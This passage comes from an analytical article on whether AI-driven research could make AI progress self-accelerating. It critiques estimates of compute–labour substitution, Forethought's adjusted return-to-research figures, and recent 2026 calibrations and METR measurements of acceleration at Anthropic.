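In the baseline version, K is the amount of experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and fixed compute would not stop self-sustaining acceleration if r exceeded one.

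In the other version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so the compute required per experiment grows with those models. Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x K/T

T is training compute, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If a test at one-thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The regression gains training compute as an additional variable:

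ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also increased.

The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company increases its compute per researcher eightfold. Its compute budget then grows fourfold relative to its wage bill. The company has responded to a twofold change in price with an eightfold change in quantity, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is ln 8/ln 2, or 3.

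Now suppose that the largest training runs grew sixteenfold over the same period. At half the price per calculation, a near-frontier experiment costs eight times as much as before, and each researcher can run half as many. The company responded to an eightfold price increase by only halving the quantity, so σ is ln 2/ln 8, or one-third. Compute became cheaper for researchers if they needed a fixed amount of it, but more expensive if they needed a fixed fraction of a frontier training run.

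Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. They consider the baseline's data better, but point out that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the coefficient on relative prices. The change does not show that the version with training compute is less biased, because if both versions are wrong, adding a variable can make the bias worse.

The estimate near zero is less reliable because Whitfill and Wu set experimental compute (K) to one-third of training compute (T). This assumption fixes the ratio K/T, and therefore the number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory variable and as part of K. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but much of that is due to this overlap. Beyond the overlap, the regression mainly tests whether headcounts moved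 with relative prices after allowing for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of experimental to training compute changed a lot.

They repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives the estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Amount of compute | Near-frontier experiments |
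|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the baseline estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different calculation lowers σ from above one to 0.89, which removes the evidence for strong substitution. The practical difference from Cobb-Douglas would be small, because the ceiling with equal weights is then more than 300 times the starting level. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of one.

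The standard errors in the table are probably too small because the data cover only four companies. Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in the data, based on their own judgement of how unreliable each variable was. This raised the full-sample standard errors to 0.66 for the baseline and 0.42 for near-frontier experiments, which gives approximate 95% intervals of 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The manufacturing value of 0.7 is therefore at the upper end of the near-frontier interval and well below the baseline interval.

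### Whether spending shows what compute contributes

Both versions assume that companies can buy as much labour and compute as they want at the measured prices. But Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and large customers may get discounts. AI companies also buy many of their chips instead of renting them. Whitfill and Wu cite research that found similar costs for renting and owning, but neither cost reflects a shortage. When a shortage limits how many chips a company can buy, the regression attributes the limited purchases to the company's research needs.

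A reader of an early version of the paper argued that the companies do not appear to be minimizing their costs. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. These figures imply that a company minimizing its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and suspected that the method's assumptions had failed.

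In reply, Whitfill and his co-author pointed to OpenAI's 2024 budget for salaries and research compute, which gives a ratio of 0.7 and reduces the discrepancy to about 3.6-fold. They accepted the broader criticism that rapid hiring has costs beyond wages, such as training new employees, and that bulk discounts make the last chip cheaper than the first. If these effects changed as the companies grew, the estimate of σ would be biased. They suggested that including the previous year's staff in the regression might correct some of this bias.

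The reader's figures for marginal output are guesses, so the remaining discrepancy doesn't prove that companies spend inefficiently. The discrepancy also affects the weight of compute. If labour had 2.5 times the weight of compute, its share would be about 0.71 instead of 0.33, and the Cobb-Douglas discount would be much smaller.

Common trends are harder to deal with. Over the decade, compute became cheaper, models grew and companies used more compute per employee. Because the regression has a separate constant for each company, it compares different years within a company, and most of those years differ in all three respects. If better software tools let each researcher manage more experiments and also raised researchers' pay, compute per employee and relative wages would rise together even if companies never responded to prices.

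To address this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument. Local wages affect what an AI company must pay but probably do not change how AI research works. The results barely changed, but if local wages also rose steadily over the decade, the instrument would share the trend it was meant to remove. The instrument is also weaker in the version with near-frontier experiments, where the usual measure of its strength is 9.9, just below the conventional minimum of 10.

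Newer data would not necessarily solve these problems, because an analyst using data from 2025 or 2026 would have to measure automated labour as well as headcounts. Whitfill and Wu assumed that all research labour before 2025 was human, which they consider defensible through 2023 and borderline for 2024. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them.

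### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The ceiling also depends on whether better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. If it also halves the computing needed per experiment, they can run twice as many experiments. Researchers and experiments then both double, so research input doubles too, whatever the value of σ. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration returns to r > 1.

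Another reader made this argument in response to the early version, and Whitfill and his co-author agreed, provided that the same advances make both AI researchers and experiments more efficient to run. But the two may improve at different rates, because running AI researchers is inference, the use of finished models, while many AI experiments consist of training. With σ below one, the slower improvement would limit progress.

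The argument also affects the baseline estimate. When efficiency rises, the effective price of compute falls faster than the rental price, and the effective amount per researcher rises faster than the measured amount. In the invented example, a fourfold gain in efficiency would turn the twofold price change into an eightfold one and the eightfold quantity change into a 32-fold one. The estimate of σ would then fall from three to about 1.7, which would still make the inputs substitutes, but weaker ones.

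Reducing the compute each experiment needs does not help in the version with near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithmic advances make experiments and frontier training more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. A company could avoid this limit if it stopped building more capable models and instead reproduced the same capability with less and less compute. It could then test more ideas at the scale of its current models, at least for a while.

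### The standing of the result in 2026

Neither estimate of σ has become a standard value. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". They question the quality of the data and say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute, which is where the two versions differ.

Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They consider the evidence on that condition mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about which methods work in very large models, but they can already predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and further research might improve those predictions. In the model, better prediction raises x, which increases the number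 of useful experiments without additional compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the estimates as ranging from Leontief (fixed proportions) to substitutes. Its simulations instead use a σ of 0.61, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation, and vary it from 0 to 0.83. With equal weights, the CES ceiling would be about threefold at 0.61 and almost thirtyfold at 0.83.

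Tadepalli's model, however, concerns a shortage of human labour for the research tasks that AI systems cannot yet do. Its σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Better software eases the labour shortage by automating more of the tasks that need people, so a σ below one does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Compute in the model runs automated researchers, and Tadepalli states that the model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments or training.

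## Forethought's adjusted estimate for fully automated AI research

AI systems have never done all of a field's research on a fixed stock of computers, so nobody can measure r for that case directly. Researchers at Forethought instead start from a historical estimate and adjust it for the differences.

Eth and Davidson made the first version of the estimate in March 2025, based mainly on the median of 1.4 for computer vision. They did not adjust for the difference between image classifiers and language models, noting only that a preliminary analysis at Epoch AI suggested an r at least as high for language models. They then allowed up to a doubling for post-training and similar techniques, because Anthropic had informally estimated that gains from post-training (3x a year) were about equal to those from better training algorithms (2.8x). They allowed up to another doubling for new capabilities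 that efficiency figures don't capture. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they lowered without a calculation to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed stock of hardware.

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden replaced these ranges with a chain of five factors:

| Correction | Factor | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | 1.4 | Computer vision, 2012–2022 |
| AI becomes more capable | 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
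| Post-training | 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in experimental compute | 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Fixed scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | Two doubling times for image recognition |
| Software nearer its limits | 0.7 | 1.2 | Assumed straight-line decline |

### The two upward corrections

Better software can make automated researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Davidson and Houlden therefore count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model with the same compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They chose 2, which gives an adjusted estimate of 1.2. Using 1.7 would give about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give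 about 1.5.

The factor for post-training is not based on a calculation. Fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools built around a model can improve its work, and some let it think faster. But the returns to these techniques may diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same, so the factor is smaller than the doubling that Eth and Davidson allowed.

### The three downward corrections

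Davidson and Houlden first lowered r from 4 to 3 to account for experimental compute no longer growing. They lowered it by only this much partly because past growth in compute had not increased the number of near-frontier experiments.

In their production function, which gives labour and compute equal weights, the cut to r depends on how fast the number of useful experiments grew relative to the number of researchers. If both grew at the same rate, r would have to fall by half, and the final estimate would be about 0.8. If the number of useful experiments did not grow at all, no cut would be necessary. Multiplying r by 0.75 is correct if useful experiments grew a third as fast as researchers. Nobody has measured this relative rate for computer vision. Eth and Davidson give another reason to expect a small cut. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth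 of its compute, so automated researchers may be able to skip many large experiments.

The second cut accounts for methods that work only at large scale. Each increase in hardware may have made new easy improvements possible, and these would stop appearing if the stock of computers were fixed. To estimate the loss, Davidson and Houlden divided Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months for image recognition by Hernandez and Brown's 16 months for matching AlexNet, which gives the factor of 0.56.

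This is the only cut calculated from measurements, but the gap between the two rates may have another cause. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute it to AlexNet's low accuracy. Their model gives a halving time of only 7.7 months for a fixed accuracy of 60%, so holding performance fixed does not by itself slow the measured rate. The comparison could also make the cut too large, because matching AlexNet takes ever smaller training runs, whereas a company with fixed hardware could keep its runs at their present size.

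The third cut accounts for software progress before full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can still become about ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) more efficient, and that r falls linearly to zero as it does. If efficiency rises tenfold every two years, it will have risen by three of those ten orders of magnitude by 2030, lowering r by three-tenths, from 1.7 to 1.2. The cut would be smaller if full automation came earlier.

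The distance to the limit is largely a guess. Davidson and his co-author suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10,000 times as much compute to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then add four to ten orders of magnitude for better data and learning algorithms than the brain has. Their full range for the distance left after automation is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Using 6 instead of 10 in the third cut would give a final estimate of about 0.85, and using 16 would give about 1.4. The straight-line decline in returns is also a guess. Returns could fall sooner, or stay near their present level until software is close to the limit.

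### Where the range and the 60% come from

Davidson and Houlden divided and multiplied 1.2 by three to obtain a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They used a log-uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so a value between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. For a median m and the same threefold margin on either side, the probability that r exceeds one is:

P(r > 1) = ½ + ln m / ln 9

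At m = 1.2, Davidson and his co-author estimate a 58% probability that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up, which they round to about 60%. The median and the chosen margin fully determine this figure.

The probability depends much more on the median than on the margin. With a twofold margin the probability would be 63%, and with a fivefold margin it would be 56%. Leaving out the correction for capability would lower the median to 0.6 and the probability to 27%. Leaving out the correction for hardware scale would raise the median to 2.1 and the probability to 84%.

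Davidson and Houlden do not say how much each correction contributes to the width of the range. The next table gives a rough calculation that treats the uncertainties as independent, so the squares of their widths on a logarithmic scale add up. Some of the ranges are published, and the others come from the alternatives described above, such as a hardware correction ranging from 0.56 to no correction.

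| Source of uncertainty | Range | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 41% |
| Post-training | 1 to 2 | 17% |
| Experimental compute | 0.5 to 1 | 17% |
| Scale of hardware | 0.56 to 1 | 12% |
| Distance to the limits | 0.5 to 0.81 | 8% |
| Capability | 1.7 to 2.5 | 5% |

Together, these ranges imply a margin of about a factor of 2.3 on either side, somewhat narrower than the published factor of three. But the interval for vision leaves out uncertainty about the measured rate of progress, which alone puts the ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.7. Using this wider range for the starting value increases the margin to a factor of about 3.3, and the starting value then accounts for 70% of the variance. The published margin is therefore a reasonable size, even though nobody calculated it. The correction for capability changes the median most. It adds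 least to the width because the two kinds of evidence for it happen to give similar numbers.

### How much acceleration the median implies

The 60% does not include the jump in speed when AI systems first take over. To estimate that jump, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Using simple models and small surveys of AI researchers, they guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

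At the median values, most of the speed in the forecast comes from the initial jump, and progress accelerates little after that. Davidson and his co-author assume that doubling the number of automated researchers raises the rate of progress by about 23%, so with an r of 1.2 each doubling of software takes only 3% less time than the last. In their simulation, r falls as software improves and reaches one after a sixth of the distance to the limits. By then the rate of progress has risen by between a tenth and a quarter, depending on how many doublings of software that distance contains.

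The simulation gives a 57% chance that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and an 18% chance for ten years. The 57% figure is close to the 58% chance that r exceeds one, but these are different events, because a large initial jump can fit three years of progress into one even if progress then slows down.

### Training efficiency and running efficiency

The vision estimate measures training efficiency, but the theory depends on how efficiently AI researchers can be run. Eth and Davidson treat the two as improving at about the same rate. They cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to run image classifiers of a given quality halved every 15 months, close to the 16-month halving time for training. They add that a company can use better training efficiency to build a more capable model, and conclude that an r above one for training is a rough indicator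 of acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden build the conversion into their factor of 2 for capability. In an appendix, they check the result by counting only savings in the cost of running a model. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times the compute trains a model twice as large on twice as much data. A fourfold gain in training efficiency may therefore only halve the model size needed for a given performance, and so halve the running cost. If the whole gain came from a smaller model, the running cost could instead fall fourfold. Counting only these savings lowers the 1.4 to about 1. Techniques that make finished models cheaper to run, such as storing their numbers less precisely, raise it again to between 1 and 2.

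From this, Davidson and his co-author conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed one even without gains in capability. But the appendix leaves out all three downward corrections made to the main estimate. Applying them would multiply r by about 0.3, lowering the range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. By Forethought's own figures, acceleration on fixed hardware therefore depends on AI systems becoming more capable.

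### Greenblatt's estimate and a reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar probability from rough figures for language models. He estimated about a 50% chance that self-sustaining acceleration through software, also called a "software-only singularity", is feasible. His threshold was stricter than an r above one because he required gains equal to roughly five years of algorithmic progress beyond the existing trend.

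Greenblatt assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew 3x to 4x a year and compute 4x. For labour he assumed growth of 1.6x a year, after allowing for the lower quality of new staff and for duplicated work. He also guessed that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. A commenter pointed out that the result of his original formula depended on the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit of time. The commenter reworked the figures with a Cobb-Douglas function, using 3.5x for efficiency:

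0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The fraction is the simple ratio of growth rates, and the 0.6 in front discounts it for fixed compute. Efficiency growth of 4x a year would raise the result to 0.99. The weight of compute matters more, since using the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's spending would give a result of about 0.4.

This calculation counts a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of research labour. Greenblatt had originally done the same, after separately estimating how much the efficiency gain would improve the cost, speed and quality of AI work. If it is worth two doublings of labour, as in Forethought's chain, the commenter's 0.9 becomes 1.8. Greenblatt accepted the correction to his formula. He also moved to about 60%, partly because Davidson had persuaded him that he undervalued gains in capability. His figure is therefore weak support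 for Forethought's, since both now depend on the same argument.

### Doubts in the 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, returned to the question in September 2026. Instead of the adjusted median of 1.2, they cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill's estimates are historical and don't include Forethought's corrections, five factors that together multiply r by about 0.84. Applying them would lower the range to 1.0 to 1.6 and leave the lowest estimate almost exactly at the threshold.

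Chan and colleagues say that their conclusion about diminishing returns relies on limited data and simplified models. They also list four other possible obstacles, of which Forethought's chain covers only compute. Another obstacle is data. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but fields such as biology may need slow and expensive experiments. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that producing good data might take a lot of compute, unlike in the past, but they include no factor for this.

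The remaining obstacles are tasks that AI systems cannot yet do and processes that take a long time, such as training runs. Chan and his co-authors say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by starting their forecast after AI systems have taken over all the research. They also assume that companies never pause to understand their systems, check their safety or assess legal risks.

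### Reading a range built from judgements

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples if the statistical model is correct. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 did not come from a sampling procedure, so it lacks this property. It also covers the whole distribution, so the fair comparison with the 90% intervals of Erdil and colleagues is the middle 90%, which runs from about 0.45 to 3.2.

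The hard lower limit excludes some results that other methods support. With the Cobb-Douglas discount for fixed compute, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI falls to 0.32, a value with zero probability in the Forethought distribution. A distribution with tails could allow such values and keep the same median.

The range is better understood as a statement of belief, like the priors Erdil and colleagues chose before using any data. Such a belief can be reasonable, but researchers can revise it without new measurements. Five months earlier, Eth and Davidson gave a range of 0.5 to 2, which is centred on one. With a log-uniform distribution, acceleration would have been exactly as likely as not.

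Errors in the factors may also fail to cancel out. Two of the downward adjustments account for past growth in compute and could count part of its effect twice. The two upward adjustments could also overlap, because post-training is one way AI systems become more capable. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. Better measurements would help most with the capability factor, which rests on small experiments and comparisons between people. Without that factor, the final estimate would be 0.6.

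## The September 2026 calibration of feedback from AI to AI research

Forethought's estimate describes a future in which AI systems do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In the 15 September 2026 version of their paper, they calculate that each additional point on an index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate the recent gain at 9%, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating on its own.

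### The three terms

Under the Jones law, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency A changes the absolute improvement per period, dA/dt, by 1 − β percent if research input stays the same. Cunningham and his co-authors add a second route. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add research input, and the extra input speeds up progress. The strength of this chain is the product of its elasticities. Let κ (kappa) be the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1%, and ρ (rho) the percentage by which research input rises when capability rises by 1%. With human labour and computing fixed, progress accelerates if:

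(1 − β) + λρκ > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives:

(λ/β) × ρ × κ > 1

The first term is r, which Cunningham and colleagues call the "return to research". They define it from elasticities that may vary over time, but it is the same ratio. If AI systems did all the research and research input were proportional to A, ρκ would equal one and the condition would reduce to r > 1. While people do part of the research, ρκ may be much smaller, and r then has to be larger for the condition to hold.

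The September 2026 calibration follows Ho and Whitfill in measuring r by the ratio of growth rates and weighting each input by its share of spending. It adds the inference compute that runs AI systems for research as a third input, alongside researchers and experimental compute. A company could also calculate input growth by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of its total research spending, but no existing price index suits this purpose, because the price of compute falls while wages do not.

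Cunningham and his co-authors set the growth rates of research inputs and efficiency at threefold a year, which makes r equal to one. The input figure reflects growth in the staff of leading AI companies and in the world's stock of AI chips. It leaves out inference because no company publishes the share of its research budget spent on it. That share may be growing quickly. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If such inference averaged 5% of research spending and kept growing at that pace for a year, total input would grow about 4.5-fold, and r would fall to 0.73 unless efficiency also grew faster. The authors justify the omission by noting that their efficiency rate comes from a 2024 estimate, which predates most of this growth.

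The calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. The calibration assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as doubling compute. If C is e raised to the power of the index, κ is 6.5 and ρ is approximately the proportional gain in research input per point. A different scale for C would change κ and ρ but not their product.

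Gundlach and his co-authors found that some algorithms save more compute at larger scales, which conflicts with the assumption that efficiency and compute have equal effects. If a proportional gain in efficiency added half as many points as the same gain in compute, κ would be 3.25 and the 15% threshold would double.

### Where 15% and 9% come from

With r = 1 and κ = 6.5, ρ has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This is the familiar threshold in different units, because a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research input if each point raises it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's language models, scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

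The 9% is an average since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Cunningham and his co-authors treat the productivity gain from AI at the start of the period as zero, because early studies disagreed on whether there was any. For the end of the period, they use a survey in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain. The average per point is then:

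ρ = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. The loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

The numerator and denominator of this fraction come from different models, because the staff described working with Mythos Preview and the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored four points higher than Opus 4.8, the result would be 7% per point instead of 9%. The starting value is also uncertain. If AI had already made the engineers 1.3 times as productive in February 2025, the gain since then would again be about 7% per point.

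A larger problem is that the condition depends on what the next point adds, whereas the 9% is an average over all 16. Suppose productivity rose to 1.3 times its original level over the first eight points and to 4 times over the last eight. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last eight points would have added about 14%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response to capability has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

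### How other inputs change the verdict

The table varies the yearly gain in efficiency and the reported gain in productivity, and holds input growth at threefold, κ at 6.5 and the rise in the index at 16 points. The last three columns give the product of the three terms, which has to exceed one.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Required gain per point | Product if productivity rose 1.4x | 2x | 4x |
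|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3x | 1.00 | 15% | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 13% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 7% | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the fastest efficiency growth combined with the highest productivity gain passes the threshold. With a fourfold productivity gain, efficiency would have to grow about sevenfold a year to pass it. Ho's rough estimate is tenfold, so passing the threshold is a real possibility.

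The productivity columns are probably too generous, because they treat a gain for staff as an equal gain in research input. Staff are only one input, and the engineers reported on their own tasks. If labour has a weight of one-third in a Cobb-Douglas function, a fourfold gain in labour raises research input by only about 60%. The product then falls from 0.56 to 0.19, and the loop would have to be more than five times as strong to sustain itself. With a twofold gain, it would have to be almost eleven times as strong. Naam similarly writes in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may do so too.

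Cunningham and his co-authors also suggest a way to estimate ρ without surveys. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to inference by a parameter γ, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older Epoch AI data imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, ρ would reach 0.15 only if inference made up about half of all research spending. The estimate of γ combines two studies of different tasks and generations of models, so it may no longer hold. But it roughly agrees with Forethought's chain. At 15% to 30% per point, a doubling of training efficiency is worth one to two doublings in the number of AI researchers, and Davidson and Houlden chose two.

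### Faster coding and faster research

The response of research to capability is the least certain of the three terms. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, say so in a note for METR, where both work, and call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Surveys outside Anthropic give smaller gains than fourfold. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed their work. The median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Looking back, the respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR gives reasons to doubt even these figures, which nobody checked against output.

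The wording of a survey can also affect the answer. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the company change the framing of its internal surveys, survey more people and offer finer response options.

Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they measure research less directly. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If a researcher spends half her time coding and starts to code eight times as fast, she finishes a project only 1.8 times as fast, because the rest of her work takes as long as before. Even if coding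 took no time, she would finish only twice as fast.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models of how people divide their time between coding and other work. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, all the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. AI systems may write longer or less useful code, which would lower the figure. Some of his colleagues also disagree with his assumptions. A doubling over 16 points would be an increase of only about 4% per point.

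There is less evidence on research tasks other than coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human and AI decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In company tests, recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference shows that the company now finds AI labour worth buying for research, but it does not measure how much faster that research has become.

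### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research, new models should improve faster. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026, the company reported a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true factor could plausibly exceed two.

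An outside assessment has since weakened the August finding. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain and would accept an overall speed-up by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

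The result depends on the choice of models and periods. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative analyses gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Growth may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Acceleration can have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

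The change in algorithmic progress may have been larger than the change in the index. Suppose efficiency had been growing threefold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, and then only efficiency growth changed. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency would have had to triple. Efficiency here includes everything, such as better data, except training compute.

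In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model, Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight. Even a true twelvefold gain for individuals would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.6 if λ is 0.6 and labour has a weight of one-third.

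Taken at face value, the polls would bring the calibration close to its threshold. If productivity doubles between two models, they meet the 15% condition as long as the newer one scores no more than 4.5 points higher. This calculation again treats a productivity gain for staff as an equal gain in research input, so it gives an upper limit.

A doubled pace also does not by itself meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's inputs were growing too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that critics of the METR study point to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, since growth in training compute did not speed up, but this does not show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

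### Narrow capabilities and temporary spurts

The capabilities that speed up AI research may differ from those that matter elsewhere. Cunningham and his co-authors call the ability to improve algorithms "narrow" capability and the abilities that raise economic output "broad" capability. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so AI systems could keep getting faster at optimizing training code while improving slowly at tasks such as running a company.

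Broad capability also accelerates only if its gain from better algorithms does not shrink too quickly. Suppose a 1% rise in A increases dA/dt by 1.2%, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If the same rise lowers the elasticity of broad capability with respect to A by 0.3%, the sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below one, so growth in broad capability slows. The elasticity could fall like this if further progress outside computing required data that AI systems cannot easily produce.

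The Epoch index leans towards tasks that a computer can check, and METR warns that its own estimate may exaggerate real improvement for this reason. Outside AI research, a narrow acceleration is most likely to show up in mathematics and programming. Gains could still spread, for example if narrow research found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

Even a narrow acceleration may be short-lived. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each take one unit of compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, which raises overall efficiency by 82%. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 1.01, a gain of 9%. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. It would also stall where there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already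 uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the largest early gains where results are easy to verify, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in the design of new architectures.

The 15% threshold covers only improvements in training. An appendix adds improvements in inference, which let the same computers run more AI researchers. The two feedback loops reinforce each other, so together they could pass the threshold even when the training loop alone does not. The authors think the inference loop is currently weak, because METR's agents stopped finding improvements to NanoGPT after spending a few thousand dollars.

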